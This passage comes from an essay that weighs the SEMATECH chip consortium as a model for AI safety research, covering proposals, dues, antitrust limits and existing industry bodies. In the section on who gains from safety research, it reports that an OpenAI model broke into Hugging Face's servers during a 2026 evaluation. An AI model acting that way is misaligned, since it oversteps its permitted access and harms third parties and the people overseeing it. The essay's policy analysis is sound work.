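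This has little in common with SEMATECH. The companies receive separate awards for their own projects, and the department announced no joint research programme or requirement to share results with rivals. The stakes could earn the government some money, which its grants to SEMATECH could not. But two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected the department to speed up private companies' products instead of funding risky, exploratory research. Another former official thought many companies would decline to take part again after putting years of work into Natcast.

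### Frazier's "SEMATECH for AI"

Kevin Frazier runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. In The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, he calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" because he thinks there is too little basic AI research. The consortium would look for approaches beyond large language models, develop evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and advance the most capable systems. He also hopes it would reduce duplicate work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

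Frazier's proposal would require private companies to contribute substantial funding. The consortium would be narrow in scope, pay for precompetitive research that the market undersupplies, share the results widely and close when it had finished its mission. Frazier wants the government to make voluntary cooperation easier without picking winners or micromanaging the research. He does not want the consortium to become a regulator, a permanent bureaucracy or a tool of industrial policy. He does not name any members, suggest a budget or say what share the government should pay.

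Frazier's plan is mainly about competitiveness. He wants the United States to keep pace with its rivals and to use AI to improve people's lives. Evaluations are the part of the plan most relevant to safety, because developers can use them to look for dangerous abilities, but he does not say which risks they should cover.

Frazier also combines two arguments that Irwin and Klenow kept apart. The first, about avoiding duplicate work, is their sharing hypothesis. The second, about paying for research that the market undersupplies, is close to their commitment hypothesis, the only one they thought could justify a subsidy. To justify public money, Frazier would need to show that AI companies will not fund enough of this research themselves. He says there is a shortage but gives no figures.

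### Checking Frazier's evidence

Frazier writes that Intel put a cumulative $17 million into SEMATECH and saved $300 million, which would be a return of almost 18 to 1. Irwin and Klenow give $17 million as Intel's annual contribution, which makes the return closer to 3 to 1 if the savings built up over four or five years. Frazier also notes that members' dues could reach $15 million a year, and a company paying that much would pass $17 million in its second year.

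He also reports that economists suspect a return of $1.40 to $2.80, presumably for each dollar invested. This figure should not count as evidence, because he names no economist or study for it. He cites Chris Hughes's book *Marketcrafters*, but only about the engineers whom companies sent to Austin. Neither Irwin and Klenow nor Flamm and Wang estimated such a return. It is also unclear whether the return went to members, the government or the whole economy.

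A bigger problem is that Frazier describes SEMATECH's work as basic research, when most of it was short-term work such as testing and improving machines. That work is a reasonable precedent for companies that want to develop evaluations together, but it provides little evidence about whether a consortium could find a successor to the language model.

### A National AGI Consortium

Benson Pham, a 2026 political science graduate of San Diego State University, made a more detailed proposal in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He wants a National AGI Consortium. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. His three models are SEMATECH, DARPA and the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War.

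The consortium would help AI developers get electricity, grid connections and computing power. It would use competitive bidding to keep any one company from monopolising federal resources. It would also fund research that no company has enough incentive to pay for alone. Pham's examples are evaluation standards, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend. Pham's safety agenda is clearer than Frazier's, but it takes up only part of one sentence in an essay about staying ahead of China.

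Companies and the government would match each other's contributions, and companies would hold most of the board seats. The Defense Department would oversee the consortium, with independent audits. The consortium could not develop its own commercial AGI products, just as SEMATECH could not sell chips. Pham does not say which companies should join or how much they should pay.

Two parts of Pham's plan differ from SEMATECH in ways that could cause trouble. He wants the government to release money as the consortium reaches milestones, but CSIS thought freedom from fixed milestones had helped SEMATECH survive. AI researchers would probably need to change their plans at least as often as chipmakers did. Pham also wants Congress to decide every five years whether to renew the consortium, so that it does not become permanent. But he would spread its work among power-producing states, defence contractors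 and universities to win votes for renewal, which would make the consortium harder to close even if it had stopped being useful.

Pham credits SEMATECH directly with the American chip industry's recovery, which probably had several other causes. In the Hamiltonian Journal, he also compares the government's $870 million with more than $34.7 billion in tax revenue, a figure from the 1997 final report on SEMATECH to the Defense Department. As with Moore's argument about Intel's taxes, the revenue counts as a return on the subsidy only to the extent that SEMATECH caused it.

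### Manhattan and Apollo

Other proposals for national AI projects use larger government programmes as their model. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo space programme because it was public and run by civilians. They estimated that either programme would cost about $100 billion a year today. They too wanted research on alternatives to current AI models and on safety and security, so it is possible to support that research without copying SEMATECH.

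*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed that the government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on safety research and disclose their plans in confidence. Developers would train and test the riskiest models in secure government data centres cut off from outside networks. The government would also pay for large experimental models that companies had no commercial reason to build, so that researchers could study dangerous behaviour early.

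FAI does not use SEMATECH as a model, and its plan would need far more government power than SEMATECH did. SEMATECH's members joined voluntarily, kept their product plans secret from one another, and could leave with two years' notice.

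## Would the SEMATECH design suit AI safety research?

SEMATECH's design would suit AI safety work that resembles testing chipmaking equipment, such as building evaluations that several companies can use. It would be a poor way to make companies spend more on safety than they want to, because SEMATECH only required its members to pay dues. It also would not help companies that wanted to agree to delay a dangerous model, because the law that protected SEMATECH's research does not cover such agreements.

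### Who gains from safety research

A chipmaker that helped pay for a better stepper could expect higher yields in its own factory. Frontier AI labs, the companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, get some similar returns from safety research, since customers prefer models that follow instructions and keep data private. But much of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from the lab. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts how, during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Preventing the break-in would have helped Hugging Face and everyone who relies on it, as well as OpenAI.

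Competition further reduces a lab's own return on safety work. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal researcher Felstead (2025) accepts that labs have some profit motive to make AI safe, but thinks the race between them distorts it. A lab that spends three more months on safety checks may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Public money would be easier to justify for an AI safety consortium than it was for SEMATECH, and labs would be less likely to keep the consortium going by themselves. In Irwin and Klenow's model, equal-sized members whose dues the government matches break even when θ, the relative value of a dollar of consortium research, is 1 divided by twice the number of members. That was about 0.036 for SEMATECH, but would be 0.083 for six labs and 0.167 for three. Because there are few frontier labs, each would need to get more out of every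 dollar, and safety research may well give them less.

Labs have one strong reason to care about one another's safety, which is that a serious accident at any of them could bring lawsuits and strict regulation for all. Felstead makes the related argument that cooperation would give each lab a stake in the others' standards. But SEMATECH's members could see the results of their research in their own factories, which probably helped persuade them to keep paying after 1996. Labs would find it much harder to tell whether their dues had prevented an accident.

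### More safety work, or the same work for less?

Suppose five labs each spend $100 million a year on safety, including $20 million on developing much the same tests for dangerous abilities. If they develop the tests once and split the cost, each pays $4 million and saves $16 million. Their total safety spending falls from $500 million to $420 million, and they know as much as before. These numbers are invented, but the sharing hypothesis predicts this kind of saving. The public gains if the labs spend the $80 million saved on other safety work. If they spend it on training more powerful models, the consortium will have slightly lowered the cost of competing to build them.

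SEMATECH required its members to pay dues, but no rule stopped them from cutting their own research. A consortium meant to produce additional safety work, as in the commitment hypothesis, would also have to stop members from cutting the safety work they already did. An auditor would struggle to enforce that, because a lab could relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. The consortium could instead fund only projects that no member was planning, but it would then depend on labs to report their plans honestly.

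Some duplication is also worth paying for. Felstead wants labs to test one another's models partly because each lab has its own blind spots. If every lab relied on the same jointly developed test, they would all share its blind spots. Chipmakers could tell fairly quickly from poor yields that a machine didn't work, but a lab might not learn that a test had missed a dangerous ability until somebody used that ability. A safety consortium should therefore pay several teams to study the most serious risks separately, even though this would reduce the savings.

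### What would a lab pay?

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and SEMATECH's standard dues of 1 per cent would come to $680 million, more than three times SEMATECH's yearly budget. But SEMATECH capped dues at $15 million, which would be about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, or roughly 0.06 per cent if the cap had risen with inflation since 1988. This is only an illustration, since neither Frazier nor Pham proposes a rate and one quarter is a weak guide to a year's revenue at a company growing this fast.

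Under the old limit on dues, payments would be too small to matter much to the largest labs. If the limit were removed, one or two labs might provide most of the money, and they might not accept SEMATECH's rule of one vote per company. Matching Anthropic's dues alone would also cost the government nearly seven times the most that DARPA paid SEMATECH in a year.

Revenue may also be the wrong basis for dues. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to Fortune, and dues of 1 per cent of revenue would have increased that loss by about 30 per cent. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so members would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue.

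Labs could make part of their contribution in computing time, which outside researchers often lack. Felstead lists shared computing among the ways labs could cooperate and thinks it would help smaller labs run more intensive tests. But computing time would be harder to audit than cash, because an accountant would have to decide what an hour on a lab's own processors was worth.

### What could rivals share?

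SEMATECH's members found equipment research the easiest to share, and the nearest equivalent in AI is probably evaluations. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is useful to every lab and gives away little about how any of them trains its models. Some interpretability tools might be similarly easy to share.

Labs could also share information about attackers, such as suspicious accounts and network addresses. Chinese companies have used deceptive methods to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. According to Just Security, no single company has all the information needed to stop this. SEMATECH's blind benchmarking is a useful precedent for this kind of sharing.

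Training methods are much harder to share, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Research into how a model works may also suggest ways to make it more capable. Sharing security practices has a different drawback, since a leak could show attackers where several labs were weak.

Unreleased models create the greatest difficulty. Evaluators would ideally test a model before its release, but a rival with access to the model could learn what its developer was about to sell. A safety consortium that copied SEMATECH's ban on discussing product plans would need outside evaluators who did not share what they learned about each model with the other members.

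An AI safety consortium has good reason to copy SEMATECH's turn towards common suppliers. It could fund independent evaluators and toolmakers, place their tools with several labs, and use the labs' reports to improve the tools, much as SEMATECH did with GCA's steppers. Smaller companies could use the results, and an evaluator paid by a group would depend less on any one lab.

GCA's failure is the best argument against using the SEMATECH design for AI safety research. Chipmakers had little reason to buy GCA's machines, and labs would have even less reason to use a test that might delay a product. Members would have to promise in advance to use the tests and to give evaluators early access. The evaluators would still depend on the industry they were examining, though public money could provide part of their income.

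A safety consortium should not copy SEMATECH's early practice of keeping results from non-members, because an accident at a company outside the consortium could hurt just as many people. But if everyone gets the results at once, companies have less reason to pay. SEMATECH faced the same problem after 1991, when it relaxed its restrictions. Companies might still pay to join a safety consortium if members could choose which risks it studied first.

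Borrowing staff would probably be harder than it was for SEMATECH. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one Apple employee with a pay package of more than $200 million, about as much as SEMATECH spent in a year. A lab would be reluctant to lend such a person to a consortium with its competitors. A researcher who left for two years, the usual posting at SEMATECH, would miss several generations of models. Postings of a few months seem more realistic, though they would leave less time to build the trust that SEMATECH's exchanges depended on.

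### What antitrust law allows

A safety consortium could use the law that SEMATECH used, which is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Courts would still judge the venture under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harms, but registering with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would protect it from triple damages.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that well-drafted safety projects could qualify because the act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, including safety tests, already registers under the act.

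Felstead's main concern is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows. His example is a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly available models. He suggests that the companies may have feared scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones, but commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. The International Center for Law & Economics made the same argument to the antitrust agencies, but it relied on Felstead's article, so its submission adds little independent evidence.

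Better evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit for AI safety. Just Security quotes his testimony that the forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start working on common safety requirements. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law is probably a real obstacle, but labs may also find it a convenient reason not to help their rivals.

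Just Security argues that NCRPA registration is rarely useful for AI security because the work moves too fast for formal contracts. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several models needs to warn colleagues at other labs quickly. Getting the agencies' advice on a particular plan often takes months. This is a good objection to relying on registration for informal contacts, but it matters less for a permanent consortium, which would have a written agreement anyway. The agreement could specify in advance who may send urgent warnings and what the warnings may contain.

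### Agreements to slow down

The NCRPA excludes agreements that restrict output, so registration would not protect labs that agreed to pause development or delay a release. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily treat it as an illegal restriction. SEMATECH offers no guidance on such agreements because its members cooperated to make more and better chips.

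A consortium's safety motive might not protect it in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition.

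*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers have already sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. Their case rests largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other companies' leaders' public replies. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

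A bill introduced in July 2026 by two Democrats and two Republicans would go further than the NCRPA. According to an article in Just Security, it would protect both information-sharing and coordinated delays that address six kinds of serious risk, including weapons development and loss of human control. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The article supports the bill, but its writers are not disinterested, because they had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

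New guidance from the FTC and DOJ would be easier to obtain, but it is taking time. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they said they planned to issue new ones (Perlman, 2026, *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*), and the FTC asked for comments by 24 April. CEI, a free-market research group, responded by asking for specific guidance on AI safety and security. The agencies were still working on the update in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *The Prompt*) and do not appear to have published a replacement since.

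Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an antitrust exemption in November but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Even favourable guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' case.

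### How existing bodies compare

The United States already has an AI safety consortium, but it has little in common with SEMATECH. NIST set it up in February 2024, and by that December it had more than 290 members, including companies, universities and civil society groups. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members worked on five subjects, among them evaluations and model security. Their results included a voluntary template for reporting risks and research on how to test for chemical and biological misuse. The consortium was a way for many organisations to advise and work with government scientists rather than a laboratory that a few rivals paid for and controlled. NIST expected to accept new members in 2025, but the consortium's current status is unclear.

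The Frontier Model Forum's membership is closer to SEMATECH's. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong. Through the forum, the members support an AI Safety Fund for independent research, which somewhat resembles SEMATECH's spending on suppliers. They also share information voluntarily, although Felstead found very few public details about how this works. Neither the forum nor the NIST consortium is known to have anything like SEMATECH's dues of 1 per cent of sales, its 220 borrowed employees or its two-year notice period.

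OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation needed even less organization, since each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models. It shows that two rivals can examine each other's work without a consortium or a subsidy. But it was a single exercise, and nothing obliged either company to repeat it or to fix the problems the other found.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could impose more duties, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would follow the model of FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not said how it would enforce its rules. Li Jia reports for the Chinese news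 site Wallstreetcn that the planners do not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. They also had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The authority would be more a regulator than a research consortium, but it could create demand for the evaluations that a consortium developed.

Samuel Hammond's Manhattan Project plan, which FAI published in 2023, would make participation compulsory rather than voluntary. No lab could save money by staying out, and the government could require access to unreleased models. Both are advantages for research that mostly benefits the public. But SEMATECH's engineers were slow to speak openly even though their companies had chosen to join. The government could force a lab to hand over documents and test results, but it would find it harder to make the lab send its best researchers or to get those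 researchers to volunteer ideas.
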